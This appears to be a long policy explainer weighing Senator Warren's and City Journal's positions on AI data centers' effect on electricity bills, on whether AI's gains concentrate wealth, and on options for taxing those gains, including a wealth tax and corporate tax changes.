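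E3's consultants give a lower estimate. They attribute about half of the increase between the 2024 and 2025 delivery years to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to changes in market rules, plant retirements and similar causes. The monitor instead compared the actual cost with a scenario without data center demand. Both estimates can be right because, when retirements and new demand both tighten supply, removing either one could lower the price substantially, so the shares attributed to each cause need not add up to 100 percent. The monitor's method probably overstates the effect over a longer period, since some owners would have closed more plants without data center demand.

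In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in PJM through the capacity market, or 9 percent of the total. That is about one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more, or nearly $9 a month, if its utility spread the cost evenly. This estimate excludes any effect data centers have on energy prices and transmission costs, so the full effect is probably larger. But PJM's total wholesale cost rose by $37 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025, and data centers' capacity costs account for at most 28 percent of that increase.

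### What comparisons between states can show

National studies are much more favorable to data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where use grew fastest, while prices generally rose in states where use shrank. The American Public Power Association reports that a regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor, confirmed the pattern. The laboratory also found several other causes of higher prices, including wildfire spending, which added about four cents per kilowatt-hour in California.

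The study's data end in 2024, too early to settle the dispute, because the first of the very expensive capacity auctions set prices for the year that began in June 2025. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that when the laboratory extended its data to 2025, the national pattern held but PJM was an exception. Utility Dive (2026) reported that national prices were still only 3 percent higher than in 2019 after inflation. Residential rates had risen faster than business rates.

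A state's average price can also fall without anybody's bill changing. Suppose a state's utilities sell 50 billion kilowatt-hours to homes at 16 cents and 50 billion to businesses at 9 cents, for an average of 12.5 cents. Data centers then buy 20 billion at 7 cents. The average drops to 11.6 cents, but homes and existing businesses pay what they paid before. Measuring the effect on families therefore requires looking at residential prices separately.

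Warren's critics cite a comparison by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, of the ten states with the most data centers. Comparing price levels can show that a state can have many data centers and moderately priced power, but not what the price would have been without them. Developers look for cheap electricity, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. Comparing states also misses costs that cross state lines, because PJM's capacity market links 13 states. A family in Maryland can pay more because of data centers in Virginia, and a comparison of the two states would count that in favor of Virginia's data centers. The Institute for Energy Research itself expects prices to keep rising as AI and electrification increase demand.

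Beer and colleagues at E3 reviewed 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication, and some of the studies were E3's own. One of these, for Virginia's legislative auditors, found no past or present shift of costs to households. Another, which Amazon funded, found that the average Amazon data center in four utility territories paid $3.4 million more than it cost the utilities to serve.

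That finding of no subsidy is useful, but it doesn't rule out higher bills. The data center in the capacity example above would pass the same test because it pays full price for its 5 megawatts, yet its neighbors' costs rise by half. Beer and colleagues also cite a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after the first data center arrived, and they say the risk of future cost shifting is real.

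Warren is right that data centers have raised bills in the mid-Atlantic, but by something like several dollars a month, not 267 percent. She has not shown that they have raised bills in most of the rest of the country.

### The Senate investigation

In December 2025, Warren and two other Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, opened an inquiry into the effect of data centers on utility bills. They wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. In their replies, the companies promised to pay their "fair share". But they did not ensure that families would avoid higher bills, according to *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), from Warren's office.

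The senators' October report accuses large technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers, according to *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* in *Time* (Popli, 2026). None of the seven companies accepted that paying its "fair share" means paying for all new power infrastructure that would not be needed without its data center, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the *Time* story, *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026). They offered to cover the direct cost of serving their sites, but argued that new power plants and lines could benefit other customers too.

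The companies have a point, because a line built for one data center may serve a new factory ten years later. But this does not justify charging households at the start. The data center could pay for the whole line and get a refund when others begin to use it. E3's consultants list this arrangement among the tools available to utilities.

The report's main example comes from Louisiana, where the utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant in Richland Parish. Analysts attribute the purchase mainly to a $50 billion data center that Meta plans there, which would draw 4,500 megawatts, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. The purchase could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible for the cost.

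The investigators also found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had regularly sought nondisclosure agreements, which made it harder for the public to examine deals on taxes and electricity rates. Microsoft told them it would stop asking local governments for such agreements, and Amazon announced a similar policy, but Google and Meta did not agree to stop. Several companies declined to give full figures on permanent jobs. Those that answered suggested about one job per megawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*.

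### Tariffs, pledges and bills in Congress

State regulators can already address this problem with large-load tariffs, which are separate electricity rates and contracts meant to make very big users cover the costs they cause. E3 counted at least 38 new ones between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from the last two years. A typical tariff requires a contract of 5 to 15 years or more, a deposit, a fee for leaving early, and a minimum payment based on perhaps 80 percent of the power reserved. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 would still pay capacity charges on 80.

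Such terms protect households from paying for lines and plants that nobody uses. They also discourage developers from asking several utilities for power when they intend to build only one data center, which should make the forecasts more accurate. They have less effect on the market price, because everyone in the PJM auction pays the same amount per megawatt, whatever contract the data center has signed. Regulators have not yet tested many of these tariffs at scale.

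On March 4, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative under which they agree to cover the energy costs of their data centers. Such promises are hard to enforce, as Nilsen noted of earlier ones in *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs*. Senator Warren's office (2026) pressed the federal Energy Information Administration for yearly reports on data centers' energy use. Outsiders need these reports to check whether the companies are keeping their promises.

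Congress tried to write the idea behind the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act set out a standard under which sites of 100 megawatts or more would pay the full incremental cost of the grid upgrades they require, according to Stan (2026), in *House votes on AI data centre energy costs bill*. The House passed it in September by 417 to 3. But the bill only required state regulators to consider the standard, as KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* explains, so a state could have rejected it. Most Senate Democrats thought the bill was too weak. On September 30 it got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed, with only four Democrats in favor, according to Boudreaux (2026), in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*.

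Congress has since passed a stronger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for power plants, transmission lines and other projects, and charges data centers more for the grid. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 on November 19, and Congress finished work on it on December 1, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). The White House celebrated the vote in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) as the act went to President Trump for his signature.

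As introduced, the act required new data centers of at least 20 megawatts to pay the extra costs they impose on the power system, including generation and storage. Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, considered transmission the biggest change. Data centers would pay a share of the existing network as well as the cost of expanding it, although federal policy has generally barred charging a customer for both. If they stopped buying power before the utility had recovered the cost of equipment, they would still have to keep paying for it. Regulators could also charge them more than the costs they cause and use the excess to lower other customers' bills.

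Warren voted against advancing the act on November 9, as did 22 other Democrats, Bernie Sanders and the Republican Mike Rounds, who opposes taxing AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, points out that senators could oppose the package without opposing charges for data centers. Jeff Merkley of Oregon supported making data centers pay but thought the rest of the bill would encourage fossil fuels and weaken environmental protections.

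### Would the excise lower anyone's bill?

The excise's revenue would go to the Treasury, so household bills would fall only if Congress returned the money to households or the tax reduced demand enough to lower prices.

The amount available for refunds is small. If Congress divided the $1.76 billion that Salinas's office expects from a one-cent tax equally among about 130 million households, each would get about $13 a year. A household in PJM pays roughly eight times that because of data centers' effect on capacity prices. Sending the money only to the affected regions would help more, but it still would not be enough. Nine percent of PJM's wholesale cost for the first seven months of 2026 is $5.1 billion, almost three times what the tax would raise nationally in a year. (Businesses pay much of that sum, including the data centers themselves.)

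The tax is also poorly aimed at reducing demand. PJM sets capacity prices according to demand on its most strained days, but a flat tax per kilowatt-hour is the same at three in the morning as on a hot afternoon. A contract that lets the utility cut off a data center for a few hours during a heat wave does more for other customers, because it reduces the number of power plants they must pay for. The tax also collects nothing from unbuilt data centers, which caused nearly all the data-center cost in the December 2025 auction.

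The act that Congress just passed fits the problem better. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of its sponsors, estimates that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The additional $3.5 billion a year is about twice the projected revenue of the one-cent excise, and it would go toward the grid, reducing what other customers owe. It equals 0.6 to 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of the electricity that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centers to use in 2028.

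By City Journal's reasoning, a charge of that size makes computing more expensive, just as the excise would, but the charge pays for something data centers use. If other customers cover part of the cost of a transmission line, AI looks cheaper than it is, and companies will build some data centers that are worth less than they cost. Making the companies pay that part corrects this, and a magazine that favors free markets has little reason to object. But an industry official who spoke anonymously to Harder called some of the provisions an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" and warned that they could lead developers to build their own power systems off the grid.

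The act may not solve the problem of capacity prices. In the earlier example, regulators could decide that the data center's incremental cost was the $750 it already paid, and its neighbors would still owe the other $5,000. They could avoid this by making the data center bring its own new power supply, which the act allows states to require, or by charging it extra and crediting the money to other customers' bills. In economic terms, the extra charge is an excise tax whose revenue goes back to ratepayers. If regulators impose the charge, there will be little need for Warren's tax to lower power bills, and she will have to defend it as a way to pay for her other programs.

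## Would wider use of AI spread its gains, or do they gather at the top?

Four things can be concentrated at the top. A few people can own most of the country's wealth, meaning its shares, houses and other assets, or receive most of each year's income from pay, profits and rent. A few companies can make most of the sales in a market. A few people or firms can have access to a technology that everyone else lacks. Warren objects mostly to the concentration of wealth, while City Journal's program mostly addresses access to technology.

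Access to a technology can spread even as the wealth from it concentrates. About nine in ten American adults own a smartphone, and selling phones made Apple one of the most valuable companies in the world. City Journal expects wider access to AI to spread income too, but that depends on how prices, pay and ownership change once everyone has it.

Wider use of AI doesn't necessarily divide the market among more companies. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models. But if the three keep undercutting each other's prices, most of the benefit can still go to their customers.

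### What customers keep

Consumer surplus is the gap between the most a buyer would pay for something and the price the buyer pays. A firm might have 20 bookkeepers, each handling 20 clients who each pay $5,000 a year. If AI lets each bookkeeper handle 40 clients and competition pushes the fee down to $3,000, the 400 existing clients save $800,000 a year. If the lower fee also attracts 400 new clients who would have paid anything from $3,000 to $5,000, they gain about $1,000 each on average, or another $400,000. None of that $1.2 million appears in the bookkeepers' wages or the firm's profit.

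The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, estimated how the gains from innovation divide in American business as a whole. When an innovation cuts costs, the innovator's profits rise by whatever part of the saving doesn't reach customers through lower prices. Nordhaus worked out how closely profits should follow productivity if innovators kept a given share of the savings, then fitted that relationship to data for the postwar decades. He concluded that innovators capture about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*

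The figure is so low because rivals catch up. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent of the value at first, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20 percent a year. If an innovation saves the country $100 every year, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and 75 cents in the eleventh. Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* and again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value.

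Nordhaus's estimate is the best evidence for City Journal's view that most of the gains reach people who own no part of the companies. But it is an average over all kinds of innovation, most of which faced ordinary competition, and the data end around 2001. Building a leading AI model costs so much that few companies can try, so those companies may keep their profits for longer, though the steep fall in token prices suggests they haven't so far. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between rich and poor customers, or subtract the losses of workers whom an innovation replaces. If a bookkeeper loses a $60,000 job this way and saves $200 on software, the estimate includes the savings but not the lost salary.

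### Do beginners gain the most?

City Journal's summer essay cited experiments in which AI helped the least skilled workers most. The best known date from 2023 and used models long out of date. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced barely improved. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and found that ChatGPT reduced the time they took by 40 percent and narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with below-average scores improved by 43 percent with AI, and those with above-average scores improved by 17 percent.

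Later results are less encouraging for beginners. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners who had been doing well earned about 15 percent more, while struggling owners earned about 8 percent less. A likely reason is that shopkeepers have to judge which advice suits their shop, whereas support agents can copy a good reply word for word. An experiment by Anthropic found that junior engineers who relied on AI to write code did not finish much faster and understood their own work less well, according to the journalist Jasmine Sun in a *New York Times* essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026).

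Workers who get more done also don't necessarily earn more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official pay records for 2023 and 2024. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time, but the economists found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. They estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gains reached workers' pay. That share may rise, because wages adjust slowly and AI has improved a lot since 2024. But City Journal's argument depends on higher productivity raising pay, and that link was very weak in the best data available.

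### Who owns the companies

The Swiss bank UBS counted just over 3,300 billionaires worldwide, with a combined $19.7 trillion, as Hong (2026) reports in *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world*. It classed 440 of them as "moonshot billionaires" because they put large sums into risky new technologies. This group holds $5.6 trillion, and AI accounts for nearly 40 percent of that, or about $2.2 trillion, which is 11 percent of all billionaire wealth. UBS found that the group's wealth had grown by 19.3 percent a year since 2020, more than twice the rate for billionaires overall. The comparison overstates how well risky bets pay off, because it leaves out people who lost their fortunes on them.

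Estimates of billionaires' combined wealth vary widely. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) describes a different count, which put the total at $15.1 trillion. In that count, 29 people held more than a quarter of the money, compared with 7 percent for the equivalent group in 2017.

The richest 1 percent of US households now own 32.5 percent of the country's wealth, about $60 trillion, and the bottom 90 percent own 31.1 percent, according to the financier Steven Rattner's *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (Rattner, 2026). In 1989 the top 1 percent owned 23 percent and the bottom 90 percent owned 39 percent. The poorest quarter of families lost more than half their wealth between 2022 and 2025, and the typical family in that group was worth $1,700.

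AI can't have caused most of this change. The top 1 percent had already overtaken the bottom 90 percent in late 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and stayed ahead through 2019. Rattner also blames tax cuts and decades of share prices rising faster than wages. But AI is adding to wealth that was already very concentrated. The richest tenth of households owned 84 percent of stocks, according to an analysis that Fortune (2020) cited, and just under 90 percent in 2025, according to Federal Reserve data. If AI shares are spread like other shares, a $100 increase in their value gives the other 90 percent of households a little over $10 between them.

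Ordinary investors also had to wait to buy shares in Anthropic. Its value rose from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to $350 billion by January 2026, according to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). The company sold shares to the public only after that. Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, has complained that economic power is concentrated among AI's Silicon Valley backers. Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* points out that he has an obvious interest, because Robinhood would profit if small investors could buy into AI startups.

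These fortunes are compatible with Nordhaus's result. If AI's owners keep 2.2 percent of its value, then $2.2 trillion in AI wealth implies that AI will be worth about $100 trillion. City Journal cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of an extra 7 percent of world output, which would be more than $8 trillion a year and would add up to $100 trillion in about twelve years. So a founder could make many billions while customers got nearly all the benefit.

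If AI turns out to be worth much less than that, its owners must either be keeping a larger share than past innovators did or holding overpriced stock. Investors have overpaid before. Nordhaus calculated that the $6 trillion gain in internet-era companies' shares from 1995 to 2000 would have been roughly justified if the companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created. They couldn't, and share prices collapsed. A similar crash in AI stocks would shrink the fortunes Warren objects to but also bring on the financial crisis she warns about.

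### How output can rise while pay falls

The bookkeeping firm shows how this can happen. In the table, AI doubles the number of clients each bookkeeper can handle, and the fee falls to $3,000. The last two columns initially differ only in how many new clients the lower fee attracts.

| | Before AI | Clients double | Clients rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Revenue | $2.0 million | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |
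| Bookkeepers needed | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Pay per bookkeeper | $60,000 | $63,000 | $54,000 |
| Total pay | $1.20 million | $1.26 million | $0.81 million |
| Pay as a share of revenue | 60% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Left for owners, AI suppliers and other costs | $0.80 million | $1.14 million | $0.99 million |

If the number of clients doubles, everyone keeps their job and gets a small raise, even though workers' share of the revenue falls. If it rises only by half, the firm needs five fewer bookkeepers, and pay falls as bookkeepers compete for the remaining jobs. The firm still charges clients less than before and has more money left after paying its staff. Clients gain in both cases, and so do owners and AI suppliers, as long as other costs don't rise too much.

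*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, describes the conditions for the happier outcome. AI has to make workers more productive, the savings have to reach customers as lower prices, and demand has to grow faster than the labor needed for each unit falls. Economists call this Jevons' Paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. The advisers think it may be happening with radiologists. Some experts expected AI to replace them, but their employment is historically high.

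Across the whole economy, average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labor's share of output. Suppose labor gets 60 percent and AI raises output per worker by 7 percent. Average pay then rises only if labor's share stays above about 56 percent. If the share fell by about four percentage points, the average worker would get none of the gain that Goldman Sachs predicts.

Pay is most at risk where AI can do a whole job. If software can keep a client's books for $500 a year, a bookkeeper can't charge much more unless the client prefers dealing with a person. Bookkeepers who leave the trade then look for other jobs, which can hold down pay in those jobs too.

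*Robot Arithmetic* (2019), by the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, can support City Journal's case. It shows that new technology should raise average wages if machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods, because cheaper machines become more plentiful and make the work that only people can do more valuable. This is a good reason to want cheap computing. But the result assumes strong competition between firms and concerns average wages, so some workers could still lose a lot.

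The history of labor's share of income is also disputed. In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, Michel (2026), now the Cato Institute's director of tax policy, says that labor's share of national income has stayed around 70 percent for almost a century. In official figures for American businesses outside farming, it was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the figures began in 1947. Much of the gap comes from how income is defined. If a country produces $100, pays workers $60 and needs $14 to replace worn-out equipment, labor gets 60 percent of the total but 70 percent of what is left after replacement. Computers wear out quickly, so as an economy uses more of them, labor's share can fall on the official measure and stay steady on Michel's. The official measure began its long decline around 2000, so it is weak evidence of AI's effects so far.

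Michel also points out that real wages have risen by more than 40 percent since the 1990s, which makes it hard to argue that workers get nothing from new technology. But output per hour rose faster. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor unions, argues that productivity gains in recent decades have gone mainly to executives and owners of wealth. Warren's argument requires only that workers got less than their share, which is consistent with the wage figures.

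Michel's best example is the spreadsheet, which freed accountants from manual arithmetic to do more valuable analysis for higher pay. He leaves out bookkeepers and accounting clerks. By 2015 the United States had about 400,000 fewer of them than in 1980, though about 600,000 more accountants, according to NPR's *Planet Money*. The country gained overall, but many of the clerks wouldn't have had the training to become accountants.

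### Layoffs and young workers

Companies have blamed AI for layoffs. The payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in March, and its share price rose 25 percent in after-hours trading, Sun reports. Representative Casar mentioned thousands of job cuts at the software company Intuit in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). But executives have an incentive to mention AI if doing so raises their company's share price. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when some chief executives attribute cuts to AI, others feel they have to do the same. A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that many of these layoffs were at companies that were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

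Employers have so far attributed only a small share of job cuts to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 such cuts in 2025, out of 1.2 million announced.

The most worrying evidence concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to find in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. The exposed occupations include coding and customer service. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result. At about the same time, Yale's Budget Lab found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment.

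Both findings can be right because young people in these jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they were 3 percent of all workers, losing 13 percent of their jobs would reduce total employment by only 0.4 percent, which normal economic ups and downs could easily hide. The Council of Economic Advisers calls the evidence mixed and cites Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that employment fell where AI could replace workers directly but rose in some other industries that AI affects. An employer can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, so layoff counts could miss the harm for years.

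### The executives Warren quotes

Warren supports her case with two quotations that she attributes to tech executives. One, a warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society," comes from an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in January, as Fore reported at the time. Amodei observed that Elon Musk's fortune, then nearly $700 billion, already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, before AI had made most of its economic impact. Amodei and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

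The phrase "permanent underclass" has no such clear source. Sun describes it as a meme that has spread through Silicon Valley. According to the theory, people have only a few years to get rich before machines can do all the work, and after that everyone stays in the class they were in. In his essay, Amodei warned of an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'" but didn't use the word "permanent". Sun also writes that most economists and AI experts don't expect this to happen, which Warren leaves out.

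In 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent (Fortune, 2025). The actual rate was then 4.2 percent. Casar turned this into a prediction of "Great Depression levels of unemployment", but unemployment reached about 25 percent in the Depression. Slashdot quotes Amodei as saying that the economy could also grow by 5 to 10 percent a year with 10 percent unemployment. The economy would then grow as much as City Journal hopes, but the problem Warren wants to address would remain.

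Sam Altman of OpenAI has given similar warnings. In March he acknowledged that AI was upsetting the balance between labor and capital and said that nobody knew what to do about it, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By late May he was less worried about jobs. He now favors "universal basic compute", which would give people a share of AI's computing power instead of cash, according to *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (Axios, 2026). That would take City Journal's idea of spreading access about as far as it can go, but a laid-off bookkeeper would still have to use the computing power for something other people would pay for.

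People who sell AI benefit when others believe it can do anyone's job, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But Sun found that people in the industry were more worried about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists" when she turned on her microphone, which is hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who has no AI model to sell, also expects AI to increase inequality, as Gioino reported in *AI will make the 'tech bro' class even richer* (2026). None of this is evidence that the predictions will come true. Engineers know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how many new clients a bookkeeping firm will attract when it cuts its fee from $5,000 to $3,000.

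### How large the gains might be

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper by White House economists, is mainly about gaps between countries. The economists ask whether AI could cause another divergence like the original one, when industrial nations pulled away from the rest of the world. They say much less about gaps between Americans.

The report does collect forecasts of how much AI will add to output. They disagree enormously:

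| Forecast | Increase in output | Period | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | United States |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years | United States |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years | World |
| Cristian Alonso and colleagues (2022) | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | United States |
| Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20–45% | 10 years | United States |

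City Journal's preferred figure is in the middle of these forecasts. All of them assume that AI replaces only part of human labor, and most are at least two years old.

The Council of Economic Advisers thinks recent events seem to rule out the lowest forecasts, because AI investment added to growth at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But building a data center adds to output in the year of construction, even if nobody ever uses it. Acemoglu was forecasting how much more people would produce by using AI, and the council concedes in a footnote that the 1.3 percent comes before any such gains.

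Executives surveyed by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by a modest 1.4 percent over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Output per worker would rise, but some workers would be worse off, and the survey doesn't show how the firms would divide the gain.

Faster growth may also come with more inequality. Alonso and colleagues' forecasts vary so much partly because the researchers don't know whether AI will replace mostly skilled or mostly unskilled workers. According to the council, the United States would grow fastest if AI replaced unskilled workers. If that happens, policies that maximize total gains, as City Journal recommends, would do the most harm to people with the fewest resources.

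### What each side would have to show

City Journal would have to show that wide use of AI raises the pay of people who own no AI shares. Economists could test this by comparing industries as AI spreads through them. If the magazine is right, prices should fall in the industries that use AI most, and wages there, including beginners' wages, should rise almost as fast as output per worker. The Danish study found almost no effect on pay, but it covers only the first two years of chatbots. The magazine would also need evidence that AI companies' profit margins shrink as rivals catch up, as Nordhaus's estimate implies. Even then, wealth could keep concentrating. City Journal could reasonably reply that living standards matter more than who owns the wealth, but growth figures can't prove that.

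Warren would have to show that AI itself is making inequality worse. She can point to about $2.2 trillion in AI fortunes and to falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI. She can't yet show that AI has reduced labor's share of income, and much of the rise in wealth at the top happened before the AI boom. To answer City Journal, she would also need to show that the problem remains where AI is already widely used, since otherwise the remedy might be more AI.

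Warren would then have to show that her taxes would help. A one-cent energy excise might raise $1.76 billion a year, or about 0.003 percent of the $60 trillion that the richest 1 percent of Americans own. That revenue could pay for some apprenticeships, but it would do almost nothing about the concentration of wealth, the first problem she raises.

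## Can AI's gains be taxed without taxing its infrastructure?

Warren's wealth tax would raise almost 300 times as much in its first year as a one-cent energy excise, and it would not add to the price of computing. City Journal's objection to taxing infrastructure therefore does not apply to the largest part of her plan. It does apply to several taxes other lawmakers have proposed since her op-ed, including some unrelated to electricity.

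### The wealth tax

The bill Warren reintroduced in March would charge households 2 percent a year on net worth above $50 million and another 1 percent on net worth above $1 billion. A founder whose only asset was $10 billion of shares in an AI company would owe $289 million a year, even without selling any.

The Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2026) told Warren in a letter that about 260,000 families would owe the tax. They estimated that it would raise $514 billion in the first year and $6.17 trillion over ten. The National Taxpayers Union's *Analysis of 2026 Tax Proposals* (2026) objects that the same economists expected less than half as much from Warren's 2021 version. Rising share prices probably explain much of the difference. The S-Corp Association, a business lobby, calls the money imaginary in *Blood from a Stone* (2026).

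The estimate's weakest point is its allowance for tax avoidance. Saez and Zucman assume that families will reduce their tax bills by 15 percent, roughly the average from studies of four countries. Those studies imply that a 2 percent tax would reduce reported wealth by about 1 percent in Sweden and Denmark, about 5 percent in Colombia, and more than half in Switzerland. The economists distrust the Swiss result because it extrapolates from very small differences in tax rates, but without it their average would be about 2 percent. If the Swiss study is right, the tax would raise about $3.1 trillion over ten years.

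The Penn Wharton Budget Model's independent analysis, *Budgetary and Economic Effects of Senator Elizabeth Warren's Wealth Tax Legislation* (2021), also projected less revenue from the earlier bill, $2.1 trillion over ten years compared with Saez and Zucman's estimate of about $3 trillion. It estimated that the tax would reduce GDP by 1.2 percent, much more than anyone has estimated for a tax on data centers. If City Journal's main concern is growth, it has reason to oppose the wealth tax too. But its argument would have to be about saving and investment in general, because the tax applies in the same way to fortunes made in AI and real estate.

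The tax would also take a smaller share of the gains from a highly profitable AI investment than from an ordinary one. A 2 percent tax takes 40 percent of the return on an asset that earns 5 percent a year, but only 10 percent of the return on one that earns 20 percent.

Someone would have to value all these assets every year. That is easy for public shares but hard for private companies, whose value can change as fast as Anthropic's did before it sold shares to the public. The *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (Warren, Jayapal and Boyle, 2026) proposes new valuation rules, $100 billion for the IRS, and audits of at least 30 percent of the people who owe the tax. It would also charge anyone who gives up US citizenship 40 percent of their net worth above $50 million.

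The tax might not survive in court. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts only income taxes. If a wealth tax is direct, a state with 1 percent of the population must supply 1 percent of the revenue, even if it has only half a percent of the taxable wealth. Its residents would then pay twice the average rate. Supporters argue that the founders used "direct" to mean taxes on land and on people. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided the question of taxing wealth, but four justices suggested that Congress can't treat a gain as income until the owner realizes it.

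### Taxing corporate profits

The corporate minimum tax, which Warren wants to strengthen, has a gap that matters for AI. It is based on the profits a company reports to shareholders, but it allows the same faster deductions for equipment as the regular income tax. Suppose a company buys $5 billion of servers and reports $10 billion in profit after subtracting a fifth of their cost. For the minimum tax, it can also deduct the other $4 billion, so it owes 15 percent of $6 billion, or $900 million, instead of $1.5 billion. This helps explain the effective federal tax rates that Ramzanali cites, 3.6 percent for Meta and 1.4 percent for Amazon.

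Congress's scorekeepers expected the original minimum tax to raise $222 billion over ten years. Warren doesn't say how she would strengthen it. Closing the gap for equipment would raise more but make servers more expensive to buy, so City Journal's objection would apply again. The Trump administration has been easing the tax. In February, Wyden asked senators to reject a Treasury rule on partnerships (*Wyden Calls for Senate to Overturn Trump's Latest $10B Corporate Tax Handout*, 2026).

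Raising the corporate rate while keeping bonus depreciation would do much less harm to construction. For example, a company might spend $1 million on servers that bring in $1.1 million a year later, a 10 percent return, just enough to satisfy investors. At the current 21 percent rate, the deduction saves the company $210,000, so it effectively invests $790,000. It keeps $869,000 of the revenue after tax, which is still a 10 percent return. At a 35 percent rate, it would invest $650,000 and keep $715,000, again a 10 percent return. In effect, the government pays a share of the cost and takes the same share of the revenue. A project that barely satisfies investors is therefore still worth building at the higher rate, while the government collects far more tax from very profitable projects.

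A corporate profits tax that lets companies deduct the full price of servers immediately comes closest to taxing AI's gains without taxing its infrastructure. It works less well for companies that have no profits to deduct the servers from or that can move profits abroad. Companies that borrow to buy servers can often deduct the interest as well, which turns neutral treatment into a subsidy. Warren's criticism of bonus depreciation works against her here, because that deduction would make a higher corporate rate relatively harmless to AI.

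### Does the tax code favor machines?

Warren says the tax code penalizes hiring. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent and the rate on equipment and software at about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. In their model, employment would rise by about 4 percent if Congress set both rates at the best levels.

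Michel calls it a myth that capital is taxed lightly. He says that labor and capital both face top federal rates of about 40 percent and average rates of about half that. His top rate for capital combines the tax on corporate profits with the tax on shareholders. If a corporation earns $100 and pays 21 percent, $79 is left. A wealthy shareholder who pays 23.8 percent on that owes another $19, for a total of about $40. A highly paid employee's income tax and Medicare tax also come to about 40 percent.

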